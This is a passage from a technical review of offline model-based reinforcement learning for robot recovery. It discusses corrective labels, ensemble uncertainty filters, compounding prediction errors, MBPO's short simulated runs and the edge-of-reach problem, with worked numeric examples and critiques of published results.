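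*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) takes the same approach for real robots. It penalises each simulated transition for epistemic uncertainty, so that the policy can go cautiously beyond the data. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, however, MOPO itself often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains expert behaviour.

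### Corrective labels with an error bound

*CCIL* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a method for imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert's actions and there is no reward. It generates extra training examples, called corrective labels, each pairing a state near the demonstrations with an action that should lead back to them. It filters these labels by a bound on the dynamics model's error instead of by disagreement.

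CCIL first trains a model $\hat f(s,a)$ to predict the change in state, with a penalty where the model changes too steeply. SDC and SCAS would then fix an unfamiliar state and look for an action. CCIL fixes the action and the destination and looks for the starting state. For an expert state $s^*$ and the action $a^*$ that the expert took there, it solves

$$s^G+\hat f(s^G,a^*)=s^*$$

for $s^G$, and adds the pair $(s^G,a^*)$ to the training data. If the model is right, the target is reachable by construction.

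A variant adds a little noise to the action and aims at the expert's next state. For the trolley in the previous section, recorded standing still at position 0, an added acceleration of 0.1 gives a starting position of 0.001 and a velocity of −0.01. The trolley is already rolling back toward 0, and the added acceleration stops it exactly there. CCIL never generates a label for a trolley that stands still away from 0, because no single action would take it to the target, so that state stays uncorrected.

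The filter uses the earlier bound for a single query, which grows with the distance from the nearest recorded state-action pair. Because the action is recorded, only the distance between the states matters. CCIL rejects any label whose $s^G$ is too far from $s^*$, and Ke and colleagues used a limit of 0.01 in all their tasks.

They checked the result on a simulated pendulum, whose true dynamics are known. Under those dynamics, the labels missed their targets by 0.024 on average, well within the stated bound of 0.065. However, they calculated that bound using a distance of only 0.005 between $s^G$ and the expert's state. If both figures are on the same scale, the average label ends nearly five times as far from its target as $s^G$ is from the expert's state, so a label's error can be within the bound and still be larger than the deviation the label was supposed to correct.

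CCIL nevertheless improved the policies. Ke and colleagues trained four robots on 10 to 50 demonstrations each and tested them with small random noise on their sensors and motors. These are the average returns over ten training runs:

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1,984 | 1,923 | 2,965 | 8,309 |
| Imitation with noisy states and copied actions | 1,564 | 2,893 | 3,777 | 8,469 |
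| MOReL | 152 | 70 | 1,001 | −2 |
| CCIL | 2,631 | 3,538 | 3,338 | 8,757 |

The method in the second row labels noisy states with the recorded action, as OSR does when it trains its inverse model. CCIL beat this method on three of the four robots. The difference on HalfCheetah is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the gain on Hopper suggests that solving for the starting state can be better than copying the recorded action to a random state.

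MOReL uses ensemble disagreement to keep a policy where its models agree. It failed almost completely on these small datasets, even though it also had access to the reward. The scores don't show whether its filter ruled out too much or let bad predictions through, and with so few demonstrations the models may have been poor everywhere.

The filter also worked on a real robot arm that manipulates small objects with chopsticks. Deshpande, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels*, replaced the distance limit with an estimate of each label's error:

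$$\lVert J_{\hat f}(s^*,a^*)\rVert\cdot\lVert s^G-s^*\rVert<\sigma$$

The matrix $J_{\hat f}$ contains the model's slopes, so the filter is stricter where the model changes steeply. $\sigma$ was chosen to keep a fixed share of the labels. In 48 trials per policy, the labels raised the success rate from 23 to 83 per cent for grasping a one-centimetre cube and from 17 to 48 per cent for picking up a coin. The success rate for inserting a small gear rose from 58 to 72 per cent, but this increase was not statistically significant.

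With unfiltered labels, the cube policy performed the same as plain imitation or worse. Keeping an intermediate share of the labels worked best. A very strict filter kept accurate labels, but they were so close to the demonstrations that they added little. Labels from free movement raised the success rate, while those from around the cube, where contact makes the dynamics abrupt, lowered it.

To filter labels, Deshpande and colleagues measure the slopes of their model and assume that the slopes of the true dynamics are proportional to them. If the model has missed an abrupt change, its slopes there can be gentle, and the filter would accept its labels there. Keeping a fixed share of the labels also sets no limit on their error, so if all the labels are bad, the filter still keeps bad ones.

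### Checking an inverse model with a forward model

*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (Yan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces STC, a method that uses a forward model to decide which of an inverse model's corrections to trust. STC adapts data from one version of a robot to another. It does not help a deployed agent recover, but the same check could apply to recovery actions.

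In their experiments, the source data come from the standard D4RL robots. The target robots have half the gravity, half the friction or limbs of a different size, and the main experiments provide only about 5,000 transitions from each. STC trains both models on this small target dataset. For a source transition $(s,a,s')$, the inverse model supplies the action that should produce the same movement on the target robot:

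$$\hat a=f_{\text{inv}}(s,s')$$

STC adjusts the reward to match the new action. The forward model then predicts the change in state under each action, and STC computes how far each prediction is from the recorded change:

$$e_{\text{orig}}=\lVert f_{\text{fwd}}(s,a)-(s'-s)\rVert^2,\qquad e_{\text{corr}}=\lVert f_{\text{fwd}}(s,\hat a)-(s'-s)\rVert^2$$

It accepts the correction if $e_{\text{corr}}<c\,e_{\text{orig}}$ and otherwise keeps the original transition.

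Suppose the source robot has a weak motor, so an action of 0.4 moves it from position 0.2 to 0.4, while the same action would move the target robot twice as far. A good inverse model returns a corrected action of 0.2. The forward model predicts that the target robot would move 0.4 with the original action and 0.2 with the corrected one. Compared with the recorded movement of 0.2, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0, so STC accepts the correction.

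When Yan and colleagues corrected every source transition, performance improved in some environments but fell badly in others. Performance was poor without any correction. With the filter, STC averaged a normalised score of 43.6 over 24 tasks with altered gravity or body shape. The best competing method scored 34.1, and a standard offline algorithm trained on the combined data scored 28.2. The comparison somewhat favours STC, because Yan and colleagues tuned its threshold for each environment and reported the best result, while several competitors used one fixed setting throughout.

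The threshold $c$ is 1 or 5, depending on the task. With $c=1$, the rule accepts any correction that lowers the forward model's error. With $c=5$, it accepts corrections with almost five times the original's error, so it rejects only the worst ones. Yan and colleagues nevertheless describe the rule as accepting only corrections whose error is substantially smaller than the original's. Their theory doesn't show that correction helps either. It assumes that the two robots' dynamics differ by at most $\epsilon$ and proves that the corrected data differ from the target data by at most $\kappa+\epsilon$, where $\kappa$ comes from errors in the inverse model. This bound is no lower than $\epsilon$, the difference assumed before any correction.

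Another problem with using the same check for recovery is that the inverse and forward models learn from the same dataset, so they can make the same mistake. In the earlier example of the line, actions lose half their effect beyond position 1. An inverse model trained on the recordings would return −0.5 for a move from 1.4 to 0.9, and a forward model trained on them would predict that this action leads to exactly 0.9. The correction would pass the check with zero error, but the agent would land at 1.15.

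### Models that agree on a wrong prediction

Ensemble disagreement can also miss this error. Suppose three models trained on slightly noisy recordings have learned that one unit of action moves the agent by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units. For an action of −0.5 at position 1.4, they predict 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Their disagreement $u$ is only 0.05, but the true next position is 0.25 away from their average.

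Any threshold strict enough to reject the bad correction would also reject a good one at position 0.5, well inside the data. The same action produces the same disagreement of 0.05 there, although the average prediction is exactly right.

A penalty makes matters worse here. Suppose the algorithm minimises the squared distance between the average prediction and the target plus $\lambda u$. An action of $-x$ has a disagreement of $0.1x$, so the loss is

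$$(0.5-x)^2+0.1\lambda x$$

which is smallest at $x=0.5-0.05\lambda$. With $\lambda=2$ the agent applies −0.4 instead of −0.5 and lands at 1.20 instead of 1.15. With $\lambda=10$ it doesn't move at all. The correct action is −1, so the penalty shrinks a correction that is already too small. It will tend to do this whenever the models disagree mainly about how strong an action's effect is.

Neural networks are more flexible than these three models and usually disagree more outside the data, which is why their disagreement is useful in practice. But how much they disagree depends on their design, starting weights and training samples. The recordings contain no information about the slippery floor, so the amount of disagreement can't reflect how slippery it is.

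One can test an uncertainty estimate by comparing it with the actual error on held-out recordings. If the errors are typically three times the disagreement, the algorithm can multiply $u$ by three. But that factor may be wrong elsewhere, as it is at 1.4 on the line, where the right factor is five.

The evidence that uncertainty scores track error also has limits. Fang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 between their energy score and prediction error, so a linear relationship accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation in error. That is useful for ranking predictions, but a filter fails when a prediction has a low score and a large error, and a single correlation gives little indication of how common such predictions are. They also created their unfamiliar samples by adding noise to recorded ones, and the results may not resemble the states a robot reaches after a shove.

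A harder test is to remove a whole region from the dataset, train the model on the rest and measure its errors in the missing region. This would expose a model that extrapolates badly between recorded regions. But on the line, removing positions 0.8 to 1 would reveal nothing, because the floor doesn't change until 1.

### What the agent does after a rejection

Limiting the distance from the data, as CCIL does, works better on the line than measuring disagreement. If the expert took the action −0.5 at position 0.9, CCIL would generate a label that starts at 1.4. An agent that took this action at 1.4 would land at 1.15 instead of 0.9, so the error is half the distance between the label's start and the expert's state, as it is for every label that starts beyond 1. A distance limit of 0.01 keeps the error below 0.005, but the labels then reach only to position 1.01. Covering an agent at 1.4 requires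 a limit of at least 0.4, which allows errors of 0.2.

A stricter filter makes the remaining corrections more accurate, but it discards the corrections for states furthest from the data, where the agent most needs help. In Deshpande and colleagues' experiment, the harmful labels came from around the cube, where the robot has to close its chopsticks. Removing them improved the policy but left it without corrections for that part of the task.

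A method that filters corrections must specify what to do when it rejects one. STC keeps the original transition, which actually occurred on the source robot. A perturbed state has no real transition to keep, so if SDC or SCAS dropped a correction, the policy's action there would again depend on how its network extrapolates. In OSR, the filter would also have to drop the value term at perturbed states. Otherwise, the policy would follow a value estimate that has not been trained at those states.

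Filtering during training doesn't give the finished controller a way to detect states for which the algorithm rejected all corrections, so the controller still produces an action in them. To behave differently in those states, the robot would have to run the ensemble, or some other measure of how familiar a state is, while it operates.

Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, make such a check at every step. They train an ensemble offline, then use it to correct a policy's actions while the policy continues to learn in the environment. A function $h$ describes safety and is zero or positive in safe states. The algorithm looks for the smallest change to the action that satisfies

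$$h\big(s+\bar f(s)+\bar g(s)\,a-p\,\bar\sigma(s)\big)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(s)-\xi$$

The terms $\bar f(s)+\bar g(s)a$ are the ensemble's average prediction of the change in state, $\alpha$ limits how fast safety may decline, and $p\,\bar\sigma(s)$ is a margin for uncertainty. The slack $\xi$ is zero if some action satisfies the constraint. If none does, the algorithm allows a positive slack but heavily penalizes it, so it still returns an action that comes as close as possible to satisfying the constraint.

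This gives the robot something to do when no action passes, but the margin has two weaknesses. Narava and colleagues compute $\bar\sigma$ by averaging the noise that each network predicts, which leaves out the disagreement between the networks' predictions. If the three models on the line each predicted no noise, the margin would be zero even if their predictions differed. The formula also subtracts the margin from every coordinate, which is cautious only if lower values are less safe. If the agent had to stay below position 1, subtracting the margin would make a dangerous prediction look safer.

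Robots that work from camera images can use a latent safety filter, which runs this kind of check on a compressed code of the image and overrides actions it predicts will lead to failure. An uncertainty-aware version can also treat high disagreement between models as a failure. As with DASP's encoder, though, an unfamiliar image may get a code similar to those of familiar images, and the models may then agree in their predictions.

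Treating uncertainty as failure helps a robot stay out of unfamiliar states, but once a shove has pushed it into one, every available action may count as a failure. A robot arm can often stop and wait for help, but a walker that is already falling has to act, even if its model can't predict which action is safe.

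## How prediction errors compound over several steps

After a hard shove, a walker may need ten or twenty steps to regain its stride. To plan this recovery with a one-step dynamics model, an algorithm has to feed each predicted state back in as the next input, so errors can compound. Researchers also speak of compounding errors when a policy's own mistakes take it further and further from its training data, which can happen without a dynamics model.

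### Mistakes that carry a policy off its data

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed policies that learn to copy an expert. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, and the policy chooses a wrong action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits. If the policy stayed in those states, it would make $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average. But a single mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, and in the worst case it errs at every step from then on. The chance that it has left the expert's path by any given step is at most $T\epsilon$, so the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps is at most $T^2\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, this limit is 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if the policy stayed in states the expert visits.

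Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the program is always given the correct previous item and has a 1 per cent error rate, it would average one mistake in 100 items. When it has to rely on its own previous outputs, their formula gives about 29 mistakes.

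The extra cost grows only linearly with the number of steps $T$ if mistakes are easy to repair. If the expert could return to its usual states within a few steps of any mistake, each mistake adds at most a fixed cost $u$, and the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. But $\epsilon$ now has to be the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits. To lower it, Ross and colleagues run the policy, ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and retrain on all the answers. An offline algorithm has no expert to ask, so state correction in effect tries to get those answers from a dynamics model.

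### Mistakes that a model feeds back to itself

Let $f$ be the true dynamics and $g$ the model, as before. The real system and the model start from the same state and receive the same actions. The real system moves through states $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$, while the model predicts $x_{t+1}=g(x_t,a_t)$ from its own previous prediction $x_t$. The error after $t$ steps is $e_t=\lVert x_t-s_t\rVert$, with $e_0=0$.

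One step later, the difference between prediction and reality splits into two parts:

$$x_{t+1}-s_{t+1}=\big[g(x_t,a_t)-f(x_t,a_t)\big]+\big[f(x_t,a_t)-f(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The first bracket is the model's one-step error at the state where the algorithm queries it. Suppose this is never larger than $\epsilon$. The other bracket compares what the true dynamics would do from the predicted state and from the real one. If the dynamics stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$ per step, this part is at most $L\,e_t$. Therefore

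$$e_{t+1}\le L\,e_t+\epsilon$$

Applying this repeatedly gives $\epsilon$ after one step, $\epsilon+L\epsilon$ after two, and after $H$ steps

$$e_H\le\epsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=\epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

If $L$ is exactly 1, the sum is simply $H\epsilon$. For a one-step error of 0.01, the limits are:

| Steps | $L=0.8$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.074 |
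| 10 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 1.87 |

With $L=1.2$, the dynamics can increase existing errors by 20 per cent at every step. A toppling walker behaves like this because gravity turns a small difference in lean into a larger one. With $L=0.8$, each step shrinks existing errors by at least a fifth, and the total error never exceeds $\epsilon/(1-L)=0.05$.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proved this bound for random dynamics as well. It compares distributions by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the environment moves an agent 1 unit left or right at random, and the model predicts moves of 1.1 units. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1, which reflects how small the model's error is, while the KL divergence is infinite.

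The bound can't be improved in general. If the true next state is $Ls$ and the model always predicts $Ls+\epsilon$, the errors all go in the same direction and their total equals the bound. In practice, errors in different directions often partly cancel. A more serious problem for offline learning is that Asadi and colleagues assume the error is at most $\epsilon$ at every state and action, which training on a fixed dataset can't guarantee.

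### When the error grows with distance from the data

Suppose instead that the one-step error is at most $\epsilon$ on the data and that this limit rises by $k$ for each unit of distance from it. If the real system stays on the data, the predicted state $x_t$ is at most $e_t$ away from the data, so the model's next error is at most $\epsilon+k\,e_t$. Then

$$e_{t+1}\le L\,e_t+\epsilon+k\,e_t=(L+k)\,e_t+\epsilon$$

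An error moves the prediction away from the training data into a region where the model is less accurate, so the next error is larger and moves the prediction further away. With $L=1.2$, raising $k$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the limit on the error from 0.26 to 0.43 after 10 steps, and from 1.87 to 6.3 after 20 steps. The limit can grow exponentially even in a stable system. With $L=0.8$, this happens for any $k$ above 0.2, because the combined factor $L+k$ is then larger than 1.

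One way to contain this feedback is to limit how steeply the model's predictions can change with its inputs. The difference between prediction and reality can also be split at $g(s_t,a_t)$, the model's prediction from the real state. The bound then depends on the one-step error only along the real path, and $L$ becomes the model's Lipschitz constant. If the real path stays on the data and this constant is 1.2, the error after 10 steps is at most 0.26, however wrong the model is elsewhere.

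Asadi and colleagues tried such a limit on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum. They trained networks on 15,000 and 10,000 transitions, respectively, while keeping every weight below a cap, then trained policies on long simulated runs in these models. In both tasks, an intermediate cap gave the best policy in the real environment. A very low cap presumably kept the network from representing the dynamics. The researchers did not measure prediction error, so we don't know how much the cap reduced multi-step error, if at all.

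A recovery path is worse placed, because the real system also starts off the data. Let $D_t$ be its distance from the data after $t$ steps. A predicted state can now be as far as $D_t+e_t$ from the data, and the recursion becomes

$$e_{t+1}\le(L+k)\,e_t+\epsilon+k\,D_t$$

Suppose a shove leaves the agent 0.4 from the data, and it gets back in four equal steps. With the same $L$, $k$ and $\epsilon$ as before, these are the limits on the error:

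| Steps | Path on the data throughout | Recovery path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 1.27 |

The recovery path reaches the data by the end of the fourth step, but the limit on its error after ten steps is still three times as high. This is because the earliest predictions on a recovery path are the least reliable, and their errors have the most steps to grow. Decomposing the prediction error the other way, using the model's error along the real path, doesn't help here because that error is no longer small.

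This example also assumes that the agent gets back to the data. On the line with the slippery floor, suppose an agent at 1.4 plans to reach 0.9 in five steps of −0.1. Each step has only half its expected effect, so the agent ends at 1.15. The error is 0.25, the same as for a single action of −0.5, because the true dynamics have $L=1$ and later steps don't amplify earlier errors. But after four steps, the model predicts that the agent is at 1.0, the edge of the data, when it is really at 1.2. From then on, an uncertainty check on the predicted states would give low uncertainty even though the agent is still outside the data.

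### Measurements on simple systems and robots

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured how errors grow in an older type of network that predicts one step ahead from the current state and action. Their main test system had three state coordinates and followed the rule $s'=As+Ba$ plus a little noise. They trained the networks on 100 trajectories with random actions, then had them predict 100 other trajectories by feeding each predicted state back in to predict the next.

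Lambert and colleagues varied the eigenvalues of the matrix $A$, which determine whether a difference between two states eventually dies out or grows. When the eigenvalues were below 1, the prediction error settled at a steady level instead of compounding. When they were above 1, the error grew too fast to plot.

Eigenvalues can give a very different picture from $L$, which describes the worst stretch in a single step. Take a smaller matrix of the same kind:

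$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

One step can lengthen a difference by a factor of 1.21, so with $\epsilon=0.01$ the bound allows an error of about 2 after 20 steps. But both eigenvalues are 0.5, so repeated steps eventually shrink every difference, and the actual effects of the errors always add up to less than 0.06. A high $L$ therefore means that errors may grow, but finding out whether they do requires looking at several steps together.

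A steady error can still be large. On the test system, a model that predicts zero for every coordinate did about as well as the neural network. Its error can't accumulate, but it is useless for choosing actions. Lambert and colleagues say that errors usually levelled off only once the predictions were too poor for control. They had drawn a new random $B$ for each trajectory, which made the effect of actions impossible to learn. When they removed the effect of actions from the system, accuracy improved about a hundredfold. State correction needs a model that predicts this effect accurately, so the levelling off in the main experiment offers little reassurance.

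Other properties of the system mattered less than its stability. More noise made predictions worse but did not make their errors grow faster. Increasing the state from 3 to 81 coordinates had little effect on how fast errors grew, as long as the sum of the entries in each row of $A$ did not increase.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether error rises away from the data. Lambert and colleagues also measured one-step errors along the trajectories of the linear system and were surprised that the errors did not increase later in the trajectories, where the data was sparser. But a linear rule is unusually easy to extrapolate, and the test trajectories came from the same source as the training data, with no disturbances to push them elsewhere. In simulations of a cart with a pole and of a quadrotor, the one-step error fell as the controllers settled the robots near their targets. The data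 is probably denser there, but the motion is also simpler, so either could explain the drop.

A dynamics model of a real 27-gram quadrotor, whose recorded flights mostly ended in loss of control, predicted more accurately when trained on data sampled less often. Such a model also needs fewer chained predictions to cover the same time.

### What newer models change

Much of the recent work concerns world models, which are learned models of an environment that often predict compressed representations of camera images. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four of them over increasing numbers of steps. MoSim, which predicts each state only from the previous one, had relatively low errors at first, but they grew exponentially. The errors of the other three models grew less, possibly because they gradually lose information about the starting state and rely more on general patterns in the dynamics. On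 a task with a spinning object, the error even decreased, probably because the object came to rest. Ranking models by one-step error can therefore be misleading for longer predictions.

Training can also expose a model to its own mistakes. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares three models on the same 100 recorded actions from simulated robot-arm tasks, with each model predicting from its own earlier outputs. The predicted images looked similar at first, but by step 100 the baseline model's images were severely corrupted in all three test runs. A model trained only on recursive predictions did better, and the paper's own training method preserved the most detail. The comparison is visual and covers only a few runs, without error figures, but it suggests that training on recursive predictions can delay this corruption considerably.

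Other models avoid feeding predicted states back in. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) introduced a model that uses the current state and a sequence of actions to predict the final state directly. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the general idea on models that describe their environment in text. With the same network, data and training recipe, a non-recursive version was more accurate over long horizons than a recursive one at every stage of training. When the experimenters inserted a false fact into the state, the recursive version carried it forward, but the fact's effect faded in a version that reasons through intermediate steps without this feedback.

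That is good evidence that feeding predictions back into the model itself does harm. Removing this feedback helps less after a robot is shoved, because the direct prediction still starts from an unfamiliar state. A model that predicts directly also has to learn the effects of whole sequences of actions, and a fixed dataset covers a much smaller share of the possible sequences than of the possible single actions.

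*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes how hierarchical models reduce the number of recursive steps by making some predictions over longer intervals. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies help but none eliminates compounding errors.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports simulated runs of several hundred steps, whereas methods like MOPO typically use one to five. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, relies partly on layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed size. If the network has $m$ such signals and multiplies them by a final weight matrix $W$ to predict the change in state, that change can't exceed $\sqrt m\,\lVert W\rVert$. The predicted state can therefore move by at most $H\sqrt m\,\lVert W\rVert$ in $H$ steps. Predictions can still be wrong, but this linear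 limit prevents their errors from growing exponentially. In a test on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, predictions without normalisation diverged after about ten steps, while those with it remained bounded.

NEUBAY also trains 100 networks and ends a simulated run when their disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the dataset. Disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.80 in the HalfCheetah test. In 21 of 23 tasks, the 75th percentile of run length was between 64 and 512 steps. The method did worse on narrow datasets such as those for AntMaze, where it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based competitor. The paper also attributes the AntMaze results to frequent contacts.

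These long runs begin at recorded states and continue only while the networks agree roughly as closely as they do on the data. If a run began where a hard shove had left the robot, the networks' disagreement would probably exceed the limit on the first step, and the run would end there.

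## Correcting over one or a few steps

Zhang and colleagues rely on SDC's model being accurate over a single step. Mao and colleagues claim more cautiously that one-step prediction helps SCAS keep "relatively high prediction accuracy" compared with methods that simulate many steps. Neither paper gives an error figure to support its claim, and even a single prediction outside the training data can have a large error.

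Jiang, Jiang and Tan's objection about compounding errors does not fit methods that never feed a prediction back into the model. It makes more sense if "compounding" refers to the policy's own mistakes, as in Ross and Bagnell's analysis. A walker needs many steps to recover from a hard shove, and a bad correction may leave it in an even less familiar state for the next one. Whether such mistakes add up depends on how much the controller gains by observing the real state between corrections.

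### Observing the real state after each step

On the line with the slippery floor, the model assumes that one unit of action moves the agent by one unit. Let $g$ be the distance it really moves, which was 0.5 beyond position 1. A controller that observes the true position $s_t$ and aims at a target $T$ applies the action $T-s_t$, so

$$s_{t+1}-T=s_t+g\,(T-s_t)-T=(1-g)(s_t-T)$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the target by $1-g$. The distance shrinks towards zero if $g$ is between 0 and 2.

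With $g=0.5$ and a target of 0.9, the agent moves from 1.4 to 1.15, 1.025 and then 0.9625. It is then back in the data, where the model is accurate, so the fourth correction takes it exactly to 0.9. When the agent carried out a five-step plan without checking its position along the way, it stopped at 1.15. The model has the same errors in both cases, but here the controller computes each action from the agent's real position, so it makes up for earlier shortfalls.

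If the floor instead moved the agent backwards, with $g=-0.5$, the agent would go from 1.4 to 1.65 and then 2.025. Observation doesn't help, because the controller responds to each larger error with a larger push in the wrong direction. In this example, repeated correction works despite moderate errors in the size of an action's effect, but fails if the direction is wrong.

The time needed to return also narrows that tolerance. With $g=0.1$, the agent takes 16 steps to get back to position 1, and a walker may have hit the floor by then.

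Another is instability. Suppose that, without any action, the distance from the target would grow by a factor $c$ per step, and that the model predicts this growth correctly. If the controller applies the action that the model predicts will reduce the distance to zero, the distance is actually multiplied by $c(1-g)$. It shrinks only if $g$ is within $1/c$ of 1. With $c=1.2$, $g can be anywhere between about 0.17 and 1.83, but with $c=2$ it has to be between 0.5 and 1.5. A robot that falls faster therefore needs a model that predicts the effect of its torques more accurately.

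The model may also omit a constant push. If the floor slopes and moves the agent outwards by $b$ at every step, the distance settles at $b/g$ instead of zero. With $b=0.1$ and $g=0.5$, the agent comes to rest at 1.1 and never returns to the data.

In a robot with many joints, the model can be right about some directions and wrong about others. Suppose actions really change the state by $Ba$, the model assumes $\hat Ba$, and $\hat B$ is invertible. The vector of distances from the target is then multiplied at each step by

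$$I-B\hat B^{-1}$$

and it dies out from every starting point only if all eigenvalues of this matrix are smaller than 1 in absolute value. One direction with the wrong sign is enough to break the condition.

Knuth and colleagues' quadrotor also recalculated its controls from the true state at every step. Outside the trusted region, it still strayed further on average with this correction than without it.

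These calculations describe a controller that uses its model while it runs. The trained policies of SDC, OSR, SCAS and DASP run without a model, so their effective $g$ at position 1.4 would also depend on how the policy network extrapolates.

### Recoveries that need more than one step

In some cases, a controller that looks only one step ahead cannot return to the training data, even with a perfect model. For example, the trolley stayed at 0.01 instead of rolling back to 0. An acceleration of −1 followed by one of +1 would have taken it exactly to position 0 with velocity 0, but the benefit of the first acceleration appears only when the controller looks both steps ahead.

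Obstacles can require a much longer horizon. Suppose an ant in a maze has strayed into a dead end, and the nearest recorded state is just behind the wall. To reach it, the ant has to walk away from it and go around the wall. Unless the horizon covers most of that detour, every useful first step seems only to take the ant farther from the recorded state, so the ant stays against the wall.

A good value function could shorten the horizon, because it would assign a higher value to the open end of the passage than to the dead end. But it would also have to be accurate in the dead end, where there may be no data.

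Looking further ahead accumulates more error, but it also makes actions easier to tell apart. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) describes a system that compares a robot policy's proposed actions by predicting the images that would follow. After one step, the predicted images were often too similar to rank reliably, so the system compares longer sequences of actions and steers once every five control steps.

### Short simulated runs from real states

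A compromise is to run the model for a few steps, starting from states in the real data. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential method of this kind, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). MBPO is online, so it keeps collecting real data during training. It fits an ensemble of models to the transitions collected so far, picks real states at random, runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps from each, and trains the policy on the simulated transitions.

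Janner and colleagues derive a lower limit on the policy's true return. After adding two of their terms together, it reads

$$\text{true return}\ \ge\ \text{return estimated with }k\text{-step runs}\;-\;2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. The model's one-step error on the states that the new policy visits is $\epsilon_m$. Longer runs reduce the first term, because the simulated data reflects the new policy for longer, but they raise the second. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps improves the limit only if

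$$\epsilon_m<\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$$

If $\gamma=0.99$ and the model error is nine tenths of the policy change, the best length is 11 steps. If the model error is larger than the policy change, the best length is zero.

An algorithm can usually measure the model's error only on the old policy's data. In a first version of the bound, Janner and colleagues therefore replaced $\epsilon_m$ with that error plus $2\epsilon_\pi$. The sum always exceeds $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$, so under this version, the best choice is never to use the model. They then measured how the error grows as a policy moves away from its data, and found that it grows more slowly when the model has trained on more data, which justified short runs. An offline algorithm can't repeat this measurement for its own policy, because it would have to run that policy in the environment.

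In Janner and colleagues' experiments on Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the runs from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step runs kept much of the benefit. They judged the model accurate enough for 200 steps, but training on runs that long gave worse results than training on shorter ones. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. The trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and they found little sign that the policy exploited the model's errors.

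MBPO's results are good evidence for keeping simulated runs short, though the comparison of run lengths covers only one robot. They are weaker evidence for state correction, because MBPO keeps collecting data from the states its policy visits and retraining the model on it. Offline methods can't do this because their dataset is fixed.

The methods also start their runs from different states. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), which builds on MBPO, points out that the real data both determines where the model is accurate and supplies the states where runs begin. The first query therefore comes from a state the model has trained on. SDC, SCAS and DASP instead start from a perturbed state to train the policy to recover, which gives up part of that advantage.

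### Failure with perfect dynamics

Offline methods such as MOPO took over these short runs and generally blame model error when training goes wrong. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. They did this for MOBILE, a strong method that penalises uncertain transitions, and for a method of their own called RAVL. The figures below are normalised scores, averaged here over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets:

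| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With perfect predictions, MOBILE's scores collapsed on Walker2d and on most of the Hopper datasets. On Hopper's medium-expert dataset, its score fell from 112.6 to 6.1. Scores fell much less on HalfCheetah and hardly changed on its medium-replay dataset.

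Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the cut-off at $k$ steps. Some states are exactly $k$ steps from the nearest recorded state, and no policy can get to them sooner. They call these edge-of-reach states. A simulated run can only end in such a state, so training never sees an action taken there. But the update for the step before uses the value of the final state:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

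If $s'$ is an edge-of-reach state, training never corrects the value on the right. That value may be far too high by accident, and the update passes the error on to the states before $s'$. The policy then heads for the states with the most overestimated values, so more runs end there.

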